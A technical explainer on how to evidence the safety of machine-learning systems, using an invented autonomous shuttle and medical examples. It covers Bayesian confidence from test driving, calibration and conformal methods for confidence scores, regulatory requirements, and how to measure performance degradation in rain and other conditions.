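Every applicant knows something about its system before testing begins, although the zero-failure calculation in effect assumes complete ignorance. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list by a co-author of a follow-up to Kalra and Paddock's study, argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without first taking many precautions. The more realistic question is how much confidence driving adds to what these precautions already justify.

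Bayesian statistics can combine test results with expert opinion, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few experts could defend an opinion that detailed. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial opinion. The analyst takes what the experts can justify and assumes the least favourable set of probabilities that fits it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) helped to develop this approach.

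Suppose engineers are confident, with probability q, that the shuttle's death rate is no higher than a design goal g, and want to show that it is no higher than a less demanding limit c. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly g if they are right and just above c if they are wrong. After t hours without a death, their confidence that the rate is within the limit is:

q × e^(−gt) / [q × e^(−gt) + (1 − q) × e^(−ct)]

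If g is 10⁻⁸ and c is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, engineers who start with 90% confidence need about 8.3 million hours to reach 95%, far fewer than 30 million. Engineers who start with 50% need about 33 million. A trial of one million hours, which is enormous for a shuttle company, would raise 90% confidence only to 90.8%. An assessing body should therefore examine the basis for the 90% before it gives much weight to the test driving.

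Some of that initial confidence can come from formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program or design has a stated property. The shuttle's maker might prove that its software always sends a braking command within a tenth of a second of receiving a pedestrian alert. Such a proof covers every possible sequence of alerts, which no test could do. The proof does not show that the detector will raise the alert, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a pedestrian in a camera image.

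Littlewood and Strigini warned that a proof can contain mistakes, and that it applies to a formal description of the product, which may differ from the product in use. In 2011 they added that the tools had improved but nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Without such data, an assessor has little basis for quantifying the remaining doubt.

### Evidence about the development process

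The other main source of initial confidence is how the engineers worked, including their reviews, hazard analysis and control of changes. Critics object that this is no evidence about the product, since a careful team can build a dangerous vehicle. Defenders reply that no product test can show on its own that a system meets a target such as 10⁻⁷, so regulators have to consider the process.

The reply is correct about testing, but it does not make process evidence any stronger. Littlewood and Strigini argued that aviation regulators were requiring a very low software failure rate and then accepting evidence that could not establish it. The industry's guidance said that no available method could estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence, and it prescribed good development practice instead.

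A company's record is only modest evidence that its next product will meet its target. If an observer starts with no opinion about a development method, and all n earlier products built with it met their targets, the estimated chance that the next one will do so is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes, this is 11/12, or about 92%. This estimate also assumes the company knows that all ten products met their targets, which it could establish only by operating them for a very long time, and process evidence was supposed to replace that operation.

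In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini argued that good practice is better evidence that software has no faults than that it fails at a particular low rate. That may be useful for a short braking program, but it is of little use for the shuttle's pedestrian detector, which nobody expects to be perfect and which has already missed 20 people on rainy nights.

Process evidence also determines how far a product test can be trusted, so the objection still goes too far. If an audit finds that engineers tuned the detector on the test images, a 99.5% detection rate loses most of its value as evidence. The European Commission's regulation accordingly requires both an audit of the manufacturer's safety management system and tests of the vehicle.

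Neither kind of evidence is enough to show that a new vehicle meets the 10⁻⁷ target. Littlewood and Strigini suggested that society could openly accept a less demanding target at the start of a system's life, as a political decision about risk. The regulation leaves more to the authority's judgement, treating the remaining risk as acceptable for entry into service once the authority is satisfied with the documents, the audit and the assessment of the safety concept. The applicant explains in its safety case how these sources fit together, and should also state there that the evidence falls short of the numerical target.

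### Why an update can devalue earlier mileage

Miles driven before a software update may not show how reliable the system is afterward, because an update may repair one fault and introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system. The effects of retraining a detector are especially hard to assess because retraining can change its response to any image, including images of situations the engineers never meant to affect.

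Suppose a fleet has driven long enough to give 95% confidence that its death rate is within the limit, and engineers are 90% sure that an update has not raised that rate. If nothing more is known, they can claim only 85% confidence in the new version, because either belief could be wrong.

Starting again from zero after each software change would require even more driving. If Waymo replaced its software every four weeks, each version would drive about 16 million miles at the reported weekly rate. Even with no deaths, that distance would only support an upper limit of about 19 deaths per 100 million miles, 17 times the human benchmark. A total of several hundred million miles may therefore include very little direct evidence about the version now on the road.

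However, discarding all the earlier mileage is usually too strict. If the maker adds a passenger display that has no connection to the driving software, the earlier mileage should keep most of its value. If the maker changes the detector, it can run both versions on recordings of earlier trips and examine every case in which they disagree. This is a good way to find pedestrians that the old version detected and the new one misses. It cannot show how an encounter would have ended if the shuttle had braked earlier or later, because the people and cars in a recording do not react. To test that, the maker needs new driving or a simulation in which people and cars react.

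## Checking whether the system's confidence scores can be trusted

The tests described so far count errors after someone has established the right answer. During operation, nobody has that answer yet, so many systems give each result a confidence score, a number indicating how likely the result is to be right. Other software or a person then acts on that score. The invented shuttle might brake for a possible pedestrian only if the score is above a certain level. A benefits office might let a program decide the applications it scores above 0.95 and pass the rest to a caseworker.

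Such rules can fail even when the model's error rate is exactly as reported. Suppose the shuttle's maker judges that failing to brake for a pedestrian is as bad as 19 needless stops. The shuttle should then brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 1 in 20, or 5%. If objects scored 0.04 turn out to be pedestrians 4% of the time by day but 15% of the time on rainy nights, the shuttle will not brake for them on rainy nights even though it should.

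### Scores, probabilities, sets and warnings

Engineers use "confidence" for several outputs that need different tests. The simplest is the raw score. For each possible label, a neural network computes an internal value z, and a standard formula called softmax turns these values into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p(label k) = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

The formula that produces a neural network's confidence scores turns any set of values into numbers that look like probabilities. Training tends to keep pushing the score of the correct label towards 1 long after the network labels its training images correctly, so networks are often overconfident on new images.

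A score is a calibrated probability only if it matches the observed frequency, so results scored 0.8 should be right 80% of the time. Some systems instead give a set of possible labels or a range of values meant to contain the correct answer at a stated rate. Others flag inputs that look unlike the training data, but a flag doesn't estimate the chance of error, because a model can be right about an unusual image and wrong about an ordinary one.

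| Output | Invented example | What a test has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | Pedestrian, 0.9 | Results with higher scores are right more often |
| Calibrated probability | 90% chance of a pedestrian | About 90 in 100 such detections are right |
| Set or interval | "Pedestrian or cyclist"; "12 to 15 m away" | The set or interval contains the truth at the promised rate |
| Unfamiliarity signal | "Image unlike the training data" | The signal appears for strange inputs and rarely for ordinary ones |

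Calibration is also different from the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. A detector that is right 90% of the time and gives every detection a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone choose which detections to double-check. Another detector might score all its right answers 0.52 and all its wrong ones 0.51, which ranks them perfectly even though neither number is a sensible probability. AUROC measures only ranking, so a high value is not evidence that events given a 10% risk happen 10% of the time.

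### A score of 0.9 by day and on rainy nights

Suppose the shuttle's maker collects 1,000 detections that the detector scored 0.9, separately from the 10,000 encounters in its main test. A detection is correct if a pedestrian really was there. All the figures are invented:

| Condition | Detections scored 0.9 | Correct | Share correct | Difference from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 800 | 760 | 95% | +5 points |
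| Rainy night | 200 | 140 | 70% | −20 points |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 0 |

Taken together, the detections look perfectly calibrated. But on rainy nights, 60 of the 200 detections are false alarms, three times as many as a score of 0.9 implies. Chance is an unlikely explanation because, if the detections are independent, the 95% interval for the share of rainy-night detections that are correct is about 63% to 76%, well below 90%.

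The agreement in the bottom row also depends on the mix of conditions. If half the detections came from rainy nights, as they might during a wet winter, only 82.5% would be correct.

These figures cover only objects that the detector reported, so good calibration does not show that it misses few pedestrians. The maker can count some of the pedestrians it missed by recording the candidates that the detector scored too low to report and checking how many were pedestrians.

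### Three measures of calibration

A reliability diagram, which medical statisticians call a calibration plot, shows calibration at different scores. The analyst sorts the results into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and plots each bin's share of right answers against its average score. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram does not separate day from night, so the shuttle's detections at 0.9 would sit exactly on the diagonal. A reader also cannot tell whether a point is based on 2,000 detections or 12 unless the analyst adds the number of cases in each bin.

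The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |a_b − c_b|

Here n_b is the number of results in bin b, N is the total, a_b is the share of right answers in the bin, and c_b is its average score. For the 1,000 detections in one bin, the ECE is |0.90 − 0.90| = 0. If the maker treats day and rainy night as separate bins, it is:

0.8 × |0.95 − 0.90| + 0.2 × |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08

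The same detections can yield a perfect or a mediocre expected calibration error (ECE), depending on how the analyst groups them into bins. The ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence because its formula uses absolute differences. It also weights each bin by the number of detections in it, so a serious error near an alarm threshold that scores rarely reach hardly affects the total.

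Small bins can make a well-calibrated system look badly calibrated. Even if a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, the observed rate will differ from it by about five percentage points on average in a bin of 20 detections, and by about 1.7 points in a bin of 200. Wide bins reduce this noise but allow errors to cancel out.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

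Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Lower values are better. For the 1,000 detections, the score is (900 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.81) / 1,000 = 0.090. If the detector had instead given confidences of 0.95 by day and 0.70 on rainy nights, the score would fall to 0.080. Both versions are calibrated overall, so the improvement comes entirely from separating reliable detections from doubtful ones.

A single Brier score mixes calibration with ranking and also depends on how common the event is. For an illness that affects 1% of patients, a program that gave everyone a risk of 1% would score 0.0099. That looks excellent, but the program cannot tell which patients are ill. An applicant that reports a Brier score should also report the score obtained by giving every patient the average risk.

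### The same score in another population

A stated probability, like a positive result, depends on how common the illness is. The FDA draft gives a fictional example of a program that screens heart recordings, with results implying that about 20% of the test patients had the disease. But a clinic might use the program on a group of patients in which only 5% have it.

A probability calibrated on the test patients would be too high in that clinic. If only the prevalence differs, the maker can correct it using odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen:

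new odds = old odds × (odds of disease in the clinic / odds of disease in the test)

The odds of disease are 0.25 in the test and about 0.053 in the clinic. A patient with a stated risk of 60% has odds of 1.5, which the correction lowers to about 0.32, or a risk of 24%. The correction assumes that ill patients produce the same kinds of recording in both places, and that healthy patients do too. It would not fix scores that shifted because the clinic used a different recorder.

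When populations differ, even a calibrated score can catch a larger share of cases in one than in another at the same threshold. The Epic sepsis model caught a much smaller share of cases among younger patients than among the oldest at the same threshold, but this difference does not prove that the model was poorly calibrated.

### Recalibration

Engineers can often improve calibration without retraining the model. They run the finished model on data that was not used in training, compare its scores with the correct answers, and fit a function that converts each score into a more accurate probability. They then test the converted scores on another data set.

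Temperature scaling divides all the internal values by one number, the temperature T, before applying softmax:

p(label k) = e^(z_k/T) / Σ e^(z_j/T)

Engineers choose the T that makes the correct answers in the calibration data most probable. A T above 1 makes the scores less extreme, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. The model still picks the same label, because the label with the highest score stays the same. The method needs little data because engineers fit only one number.

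For that reason it also cannot repair the shuttle's scores. With two possible labels, dividing the internal values by T divides the logarithm of the odds by T. A score of 0.9 has log-odds of ln 9 ≈ 2.20. Lowering it to 0.70 for rainy nights requires log-odds of 0.85, and so a T of about 2.6. Raising it to 0.95 for daytime requires log-odds of 2.94, and so a T of about 0.75. A compromise T would leave the scores wrong in at least one condition, and the pooled detections at 0.9 give the maker no reason to change anything.

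Isotonic regression is more flexible than temperature scaling. It replaces each score with an observed frequency of correct detections, while ensuring that a higher score never gets a lower frequency. Suppose detections scored 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 are right 65%, 60% and 82% of the time, with 100 detections in each group. The first two frequencies are in the wrong order, so the algorithm merges the groups and assigns 62.5% to both. This method can correct errors of almost any shape, but it needs more data, and with few detections it will fit random variation in the sample. Merging also removes the distinction between scores of 0.6 and 0.7.

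A more flexible function does not solve the rainy-night problem, because any function that receives only the score must convert every 0.9 to the same number. The maker could fit one function for daytime and another for rainy nights, but the shuttle would then have to identify which condition it is in. If a faulty rain sensor made it apply the daytime function on a rainy night, detections that are right 70% of the time would receive a confidence of 95%, which is even further from 70% than the original 0.9. The evidence for the confidence score therefore has to include evidence that the rain sensor works.

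### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of a single probability. Its guarantee holds for any model, even one with badly calibrated scores. The usual version works as follows:

1. The maker chooses an acceptable error rate α, such as 10%.
2. It takes n calibration images with known labels and calculates 1 minus the model's score for the correct label of each. A high value means that the correct label surprised the model.
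3. It sorts these values from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. This value is the cut-off.
4. For each new image, the set contains every label for which 1 minus the score is no higher than the cut-off.

With 99 calibration images and an α of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th value. Suppose it is 0.85. The set then contains every label with a score of at least 0.15. If the model gives an object 0.55 for pedestrian, 0.35 for cyclist and 0.10 for lamp post, the set is "pedestrian or cyclist".

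The set is guaranteed to contain the correct label at least 90% of the time if the new image comes from the same source as the 99 others. In that case, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined order, so the chance that it falls in the first 90 is at least 90%.

That argument holds only if the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Calibrating on summer images and using the system in winter would violate this assumption, as would calibrating on 99 neighbouring frames from one video.

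The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. Suppose the sets contain the correct label 94% of the time by day and 74% on rainy nights. If rainy nights make up one-fifth of cases, the overall rate is exactly 90%, but if they make up half, it falls to 84%. Even with a stable mix, the true rate depends on which calibration images the maker happened to collect. It typically varies around 90% by about three percentage points with 99 images and about one with 1,000.

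An applicant could satisfy the guarantee by always listing every label, so the report should include the size of the sets. The set "pedestrian or lamp post" may contain the correct label but still not determine whether the shuttle should brake.

The maker can restore the guarantee for each condition by calibrating separately for each one, provided the shuttle can identify the condition. Alternatively, the maker can give more weight to calibration images from conditions that will be more common in service than in the calibration set. This works only if the maker knows how common each condition will be and has images from those conditions.

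The limits on evidence about rare failures also apply to conformal prediction. To set a cut-off for an error rate of α, the maker needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases. That is nine cases for an error rate of 10%, but almost ten million for an error rate of one in ten million. A conformal guarantee of 90% or 99% is therefore far too weak to replace a safety target, and an assessing body should treat it as evidence about ordinary uncertainty.

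### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, the system answers only when its score is high enough and leaves the other cases to a person or a fallback. Analysts judge it by plotting the error rate among the answered cases against the share of cases answered. Suppose a program reads 1,000 X-rays, again with invented figures:

| Minimum score | Cases answered | Errors among them | Error rate |
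|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 500 | 10 | 2% |

If the scores had no relation to the errors, the error rate would stay at 10% no matter what share of the cases the program answered. With perfect ranking, the error rate would be zero until the program answered more than 900 cases. The curve therefore measures ranking and overall accuracy rather than calibration.

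A maker might advertise the 2% error rate, but the hospital's doctors still have to read the other 500 X-rays, which include 90 of the program's 100 errors. If doctors misread 10% of them, they make 50 errors, and the hospital's total is 60. If these X-rays are also hard for doctors and they misread 20%, the total is 110, more than the program would have made alone. An applicant should test the program and the doctors together, with a realistic number of cases per doctor.

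A threshold chosen on mixed data can fail in the conditions where the system most needs to hand cases to someone else. If the shuttle accepted every detection scored 0.9, it would accept all 200 from rainy nights, although 30% of them are wrong. The maker needs a separate curve for each condition, showing both the error rate and the share of cases the system hands over. If the shuttle asked a remote operator for help with 2% of objects by day and 40% on rainy nights, an average of 10% would be useless for deciding how many operators to schedule.

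### What the rules say about confidence

In its non-binding draft, the FDA asks applicants for "an explanation of any calibration of the model output" and of how they chose their thresholds. Because of the word "any", an applicant that did no calibration could answer the first request in one sentence. Elsewhere the draft uses "calibration" to mean the regular adjustments users make to keep a device working properly, so readers have to check which meaning applies.

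The FDA comes closer to asking for a calibration test when a device predicts the course of an illness, saying that such prognostic tools may need calibration analysis, among other methods. It lists the calibration plot as one way to evaluate devices that give a continuous risk score. Where users can choose between operating points, such as a sensitive and a strict alarm setting, the labelling should give the performance for each, with subgroup results where applicable.

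The draft also says that information on the uncertainty of a device's outputs helps reviewers interpret those outputs, and it suggests studies of repeatability and reproducibility. In a repeatability study, the same operator measures the same patient several times with the same device, while a reproducibility study varies the operators and devices. These studies can show, for example, that a skin program gives the same mole a score of 0.6 in one photograph and 0.95 in another, which would make any threshold between those scores unreliable.

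Repeatability results cannot establish calibration because, as the FDA notes, a precision study does not measure whether the diagnosis is correct. A program that gave the same healthy patient a 90% risk of cancer ten times in a row would have perfect repeatability. A file whose only evidence on uncertainty is repeatability results therefore does not show whether 90% of patients given a 90% risk actually have cancer.

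For generative AI, the FDA is considering a more direct test. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that helps companies obtain device clearance, lists ten elements that the agency might use for benchmarking. One is "Calibration, uncertainty, clinical deferral", which treats false confidence about contested or outdated information as a safety failure. Two others address excessive caution, since a device could avoid false confidence by refusing to answer or by sending every patient to the emergency department. None of this is a requirement yet. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's alert, notes that the FDA's paper is neither draft guidance nor a proposed rule, and that formal policy could take months or years.

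The EU AI Act does not explicitly require validation of confidence scores, and neither Article 13 nor Article 15 mentions calibration or confidence. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and requires providers to declare the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers, the organisations that use a system, to interpret its output and use it appropriately.

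There is a good argument that the duty to test confidence scores is implicit. If a program tells a caseworker that someone is "95% likely to be ineligible" and such results are right only 70% of the time, the caseworker cannot interpret the output properly. But a provider that assesses its own system can read "accuracy" as the share of correct decisions and leave the percentages untested. Harmonised standards could settle the question by prescribing a measure and a method, but most were still unfinished in July 2026.

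In aviation, EASA's concept paper lists the particular sources of uncertainty in machine learning among the main challenges. EASA's *CoDANN II*, a report written with the company Daedalean, covers uncertainty estimation and its validation in the chapter on safety assessment. Neither these documents nor EASA's proposed specifications make it mandatory to validate a confidence score, but an applicant whose safety argument relies on such a score would still have to justify it.

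GlobalAutoRegs's list of 2026 documents for the UN's work on automated vehicles includes a paper from China on evaluating the uncertainty of object detectors. The paper is one participant's submission and has no legal force. The practical reason to test the shuttle's confidence scores comes from the hazard analysis. If braking depends on a score threshold, an error in the score can cause a collision, whether or not a rule mentions calibration.

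### A test protocol for confidence scores

The maker should first write down what each score refers to. For the shuttle, 0.9 might mean a 90% chance that a pedestrian stands within half a metre of the marked position. If the maker counted any pedestrian in the image as a match, the same scores would look better. The maker also has to use a fixed rule to choose one detection per encounter.

Next, it divides its recordings by evening into three sets, one for training, one for fitting the recalibration function and one for the final test. The test set needs enough cases in every declared condition near the thresholds that the shuttle actually uses. A rough formula for the number is:

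n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected frequency and d is the acceptable margin on either side. To measure a frequency near 90% to within three percentage points, the maker needs about 385 independent detections in each condition. Near the 5% braking threshold, it needs about 1,825 candidates for a margin of one point. Many of these will be objects the shuttle would normally ignore, so the maker must record them specially for the test.

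The acceptance criterion should depend on which errors are dangerous. Just below the braking threshold, a score that is too low is the serious error, because the shuttle then drives on towards a person. The maker could require that, in every condition, the upper end of the confidence interval for the share of pedestrians among objects scored just below the threshold stays under 5%. At high scores, overconfidence mainly causes needless braking, so the maker could allow a wider margin.

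The test must use the released version, including the recalibration function and all thresholds. Engineers often compress a model to run on a vehicle's computer by storing its numbers less precisely. This can shift confidence scores while leaving almost every label unchanged, so comparing labels alone would not reveal the shift. In medical devices that use generative AI, the supplier of the underlying model may be the one who changes it. Innolitics reports that the FDA has asked for views on how device makers should handle such updates.

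Where people act on the score, the maker also has to test whether they interpret it correctly. A doctor who sees "90%" beside a scan might take it as the probability of disease, the program's general accuracy or the severity of the finding. The FDA draft warns that users are more likely to make errors of interpretation when they have little training or must act urgently. For complex devices, it suggests a clinical feasibility study that records how users interpret the outputs and what they do next.

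Such a study should include cases in which the program is confidently wrong. Suppose doctors find 85 of 100 fractures without the program and 92 with it. They could still do worse on the ten fractures to which the program gave very low scores, finding eight on their own but only three with the program. The maker would then have to change how the program displays its scores, or stop displaying them, even if the scores were perfectly calibrated.

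## Finding and documenting the conditions in which performance degrades

The shuttle's detector misses one pedestrian in ten on rainy nights, but "rainy" covers anything from drizzle to 5 mm of rain an hour, the ODD's limit. The maker has to find out how the miss rate changes as the rain gets heavier, and what else raises it, before deciding what to do about those nights.

A degradation condition is an operating condition in which performance falls measurably, whether or not it stays acceptable. Inside the operational design domain (ODD), the loss may be gradual, with the detector missing a few more people for each extra millimetre of rain an hour. Near the edge of the ODD, it may be abrupt. For example, at 5.5 mm an hour, raindrops on the camera lens might merge into a film, and the detector might then miss almost everyone. Outside the ODD, in snow for instance, the maker doesn't promise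 any level of performance, but the file still has to describe what happens if the system ends up there.

The maker should test in heavier rain than its own limit allows because the shuttle will sometimes drive in it. If the rain sensor reads 20% too low, it shows 5 mm an hour when 6.25 mm is falling. The shuttle also cannot stop the moment it leaves the ODD. The European Commission's 2022 regulation on automated vehicles requires it to stop in the safest possible place. If that is a lay-by 200 metres away, the shuttle takes 24 seconds to reach it at 30 km/h, and during that time passengers and pedestrians depend on a detector working outside its stated conditions.

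### Finding candidate conditions

ISO 21448, a voluntary international standard, deals with hazards that arise in road vehicles even when nothing is broken. Its central term is the triggering condition, a circumstance that turns a weakness in the design into dangerous behaviour. For example, if the weakness is that the detector was trained on few images of umbrellas, the triggering condition is a person with an umbrella on a wet night. The Commission's regulation similarly distinguishes "functional safety", which concerns malfunctions, from "operational safety", which concerns missed detections, disturbances such as fog, shadows or sunlight, and foreseeable misuse.

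Experts can identify many conditions that might degrade performance through analysis alone. In a hazard analysis, they trace the image from the street through the lens, sensor and software, and identify what could degrade it at each step. Records of earlier driving supply other conditions. Under the regulation, the values used in critical scenarios should not be limited to those already observed in databases, so a manufacturer whose heaviest recorded rain is 4 mm an hour needs to include heavier rain.

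Incident records from the field are realistic, but they understate misses compared with false alarms. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that "a miss leaves no trace at run time". Passengers annoyed by a needless stop may complain, but a shuttle that passes an undetected pedestrian at a distance of one metre records an uneventful trip, unless another sensor or a person noticed.

In a stepwise stress test, engineers make one factor worse in small steps until the system fails its criterion. The shuttle's maker could place pedestrian dummies under sprinklers and gradually increase the water. Such a test can show where performance abruptly fails, which a comparison of only "dry" and "wet" would not. The test varies only one factor, so the maker still needs separate tests of dangerous combinations, such as rain with a dirty lens.

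Image corruption is a cheaper way to test how conditions affect performance. Software adds artificial fog, blur or noise to existing pictures at several levels of severity. Every version shows the same pedestrians, so a change in detection between versions cannot come from a different set of people.

Sensor faults need separate tests. The regulation requires the approval authority to check how the driving system reacts to a fault in any individual unit, using signals that imitate the failure. A camera that keeps sending a ten-second-old picture of an empty street is more dangerous than one that sends a black image, because the old picture looks normal and the fault is harder to notice. Even a one-degree error in mounting the camera makes a pedestrian 20 metres away appear about 35 cm from the true position, so the manufacturer must state any installation tolerances that are critical to performance.

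Some failures are caused deliberately through adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, such as a pattern on a jacket that causes a detector to overlook the wearer. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists these among the attacks that providers must counter where appropriate, along with tampering with training data. The article does not prescribe a test method and only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. The shuttle's maker must instead analyse cyber threats under UN vehicle rules. In either case, the results belong in a separate part of the file. An attacker searches for inputs that fail, so finding one proves that the weakness exists but does not provide a failure rate that the maker could average with its results for rain.

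### Two studies of degradation in real weather

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images and tested them, without further training, on real scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The detectors' mean average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses objects or raises false alarms, dropped at night by up to 62.9% from its clear-weather level.

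That figure does not predict how a product will perform if its maker also trained it on night images. The clear and bad-weather images also came from different data sets, so differences in cameras and streets may explain part of the drop. The researchers found that performance on buses was the most sensitive to the weather, but the fog images contained only 23 buses.

The study also rates each detector by the average share of its clear-weather score that it keeps in the four bad conditions. The lowest share was 69%. This index is useful for comparing how detectors react to weather, but it can rank a poor detector above a better one, so an assessing body needs the actual miss rates. For example, a detector that falls from 0.40 to 0.36 keeps 90% of its score and counts as "highly robust" on the study's scale. One that falls from 0.70 to 0.50 keeps 71% and counts as "moderately weak", although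 it scores higher in both clear and bad weather.

Bad weather does not always make results worse. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested a system for finding traffic signs on 221,068 sequences from more than 2,500 hours of driving:

| Condition | Share of signs missed |
|---|---|
| Fog | 0.72% |
| Clear weather | 0.52% |
| Moderate rain | 0.34% |
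| Heavy snow | 0.27% |
| Day | 0.67% |
| Night | 0.17% |
| Motorway | 1.16% |

A hazard analysis would probably have listed night and snow among the main dangers and might have omitted motorways. The researchers suggest that cars drove more slowly at night, which gave the system more images of each sign. They also warn that people checking the recordings have trouble seeing distant signs in the dark, so the true miss rate at night may be higher than measured. The shuttle's maker therefore has to monitor the speed of its test vehicle as well as check for pedestrians its workers overlooked. If the vehicle drove slowly in heavy rain, the measured miss rate would be lower than the rate at normal speed.

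### How well artificial weather predicts the real kind

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared how a range of models performed on artificially damaged images and on photographs of real bad conditions. The models label every pixel of a street scene as road, person, car and so on. A correlation of 1 would mean that results on the artificial images predicted the differences between models perfectly, and 0 would mean that they did not help. Squaring the correlation gives the share of those differences that a straight-line prediction accounts for:

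| Artificial condition | Correlation with real performance | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all types | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Changed brightness | 0.270 | 7% |

The researchers conclude that artificial damage is a reliable substitute for real conditions when comparing models overall, though not every type of damage is. The weak results matter most for the shuttle, because changing the brightness did not reproduce real night scenes. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same pattern but adds little independent support, because it used the same collections of real and artificial conditions.

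Even a high correlation between models' scores in artificial and real snow would not establish a miss rate. If every model scored 30 points lower in real snow, the correlation could still be perfect. A maker can use tests in artificial snow to choose between two detectors, but not to show that either misses fewer than 2% of pedestrians in real snow.

Artificial weather that looks realistic may still affect a system differently from real weather. For *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for programs that count people in crowds, researchers adjusted artificial rain and snow until selected measures of the images' appearance fell within the range of real ones. The researchers say this checks appearance, not whether the robustness results carry over. Artificial weather is therefore best for cheaply finding conditions that might degrade performance. The maker then has to confirm them outdoors, and it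 should test real fog and real darkness even if the artificial versions caused no trouble.

### A degradation curve for the shuttle

A degradation curve plots performance against the severity of a condition. The shuttle's maker has rain-gauge readings for its 200 rainy-night encounters and sorts them into three bands, all within the ODD. The figures are invented, and the intervals use the Wilson formula from the section on testing by operating condition:

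| Rain at night | Encounters | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light (up to 2 mm an hour) | 50 | 1 | 2.0% | 0.4% to 10.5% |
| Moderate (2 to 3.5 mm) | 75 | 4 | 5.3% | 2.1% to 12.9% |
| Heavy (3.5 to 5 mm) | 75 | 15 | 20.0% | 12.5% to 30.4% |

Three-quarters of the misses happened in heavy rain, and chance cannot plausibly explain that. Limiting night service to light rain might not be enough to meet the maker's 2% limit. The observed rate in light rain just meets it, but the interval reaches 10.5%, so the true rate could be five times the limit. The data also do not show that light rain is safer than moderate rain. If the two were equally difficult, there would be a one-in-three chance that no more than one of the five misses in these bands would fall in light rain.

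The maker could fit a smooth curve through all 200 encounters, which would narrow the interval for light rain by using information from the other bands. But this requires assuming that performance changes smoothly, which is false if the system fails abruptly. The maker should also fix the bands in advance, like its acceptance criteria, so that it cannot move the boundary to 1.8 mm to exclude a miss at 1.9 mm.

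### Choosing what to do

More testing could show that the detector meets its limit in light rain, but only if its true miss rate is well below that limit. Even if the true rate is 1%, the test would need the roughly 1,300 encounters calculated earlier, which would take 65 evenings of light rain at 20 encounters an evening. If the true rate is 2%, a longer test will not help, because the detector is not below the limit.

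Restricting use is faster. If the shuttle does not run on rainy nights, its expected miss rate in service falls from about 2.0% to 0.6%, but it loses 15% of the expected encounters and many winter-evening passengers. Keeping the nights with light rain would also give an average of about 0.6%, assuming the same mix of rain as in the test, but that average does not justify keeping them because it obscures the risk to people out in light rain. On the present evidence, the maker should exclude all rainy nights and apply to add light rain later.

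The maker might improve the system by training it on more rainy nights or keeping the lens clear. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) describes a small outdoor test of an air-pressure system for a vehicle's camera. The detector found pedestrians 100% of the time in dry weather, 8.3% of the time in rain and 41.6% of the time in rain with the air system running. Detection in rain was five times better with the air system but still far from good enough, so the maker has to compare an improved system with the acceptance criterion as well as with the old version.

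The maker could also lower the score at which the shuttle reports a pedestrian. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, a single threshold for all weather failed to keep misses within 20% in fog. Separate thresholds for each kind of weather succeeded, but produced between 1.6 and 117 false alarms per image. A shuttle that braked for all of those might be unusable, and a 20% miss rate is still ten times the limit its maker has set.

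Finally, the maker could add a safeguard, such as a lower speed in the rain. The Commission's regulation lists temporary speed limits as one way to handle adverse conditions. At 15 km/h the shuttle needs about two metres to stop after detecting someone, compared with seven at 30 km/h. A lower speed helps if the detector finds people late, but much less if it never finds them, so the maker has to check which happened in the 20 misses before relying on it.

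### Writing the limits down

Under the AI Act, the instructions for use must state what may affect a system's accuracy. In the European Commission's text of Article 13, this requirement covers "known and foreseeable circumstances". The instructions must also state any "known or foreseeable" circumstance that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse. If the "and" is read literally, a provider could omit from its accuracy statement a condition that it could foresee but never tested, but would still have to include it in the risk statement if it could endanger someone.

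According to the European Commission's Annex IV page, the technical documentation must cover limitations in performance, foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk, as well as accuracy figures and test reports. A full degradation curve fits well there. Under the European Union's Article 25, as amended in 2026, a company that turns someone else's system into its own high-risk product can demand information about "known limitations and failure modes" from the original provider. The original provider doesn't have this duty if it had clearly ruled out such a change.

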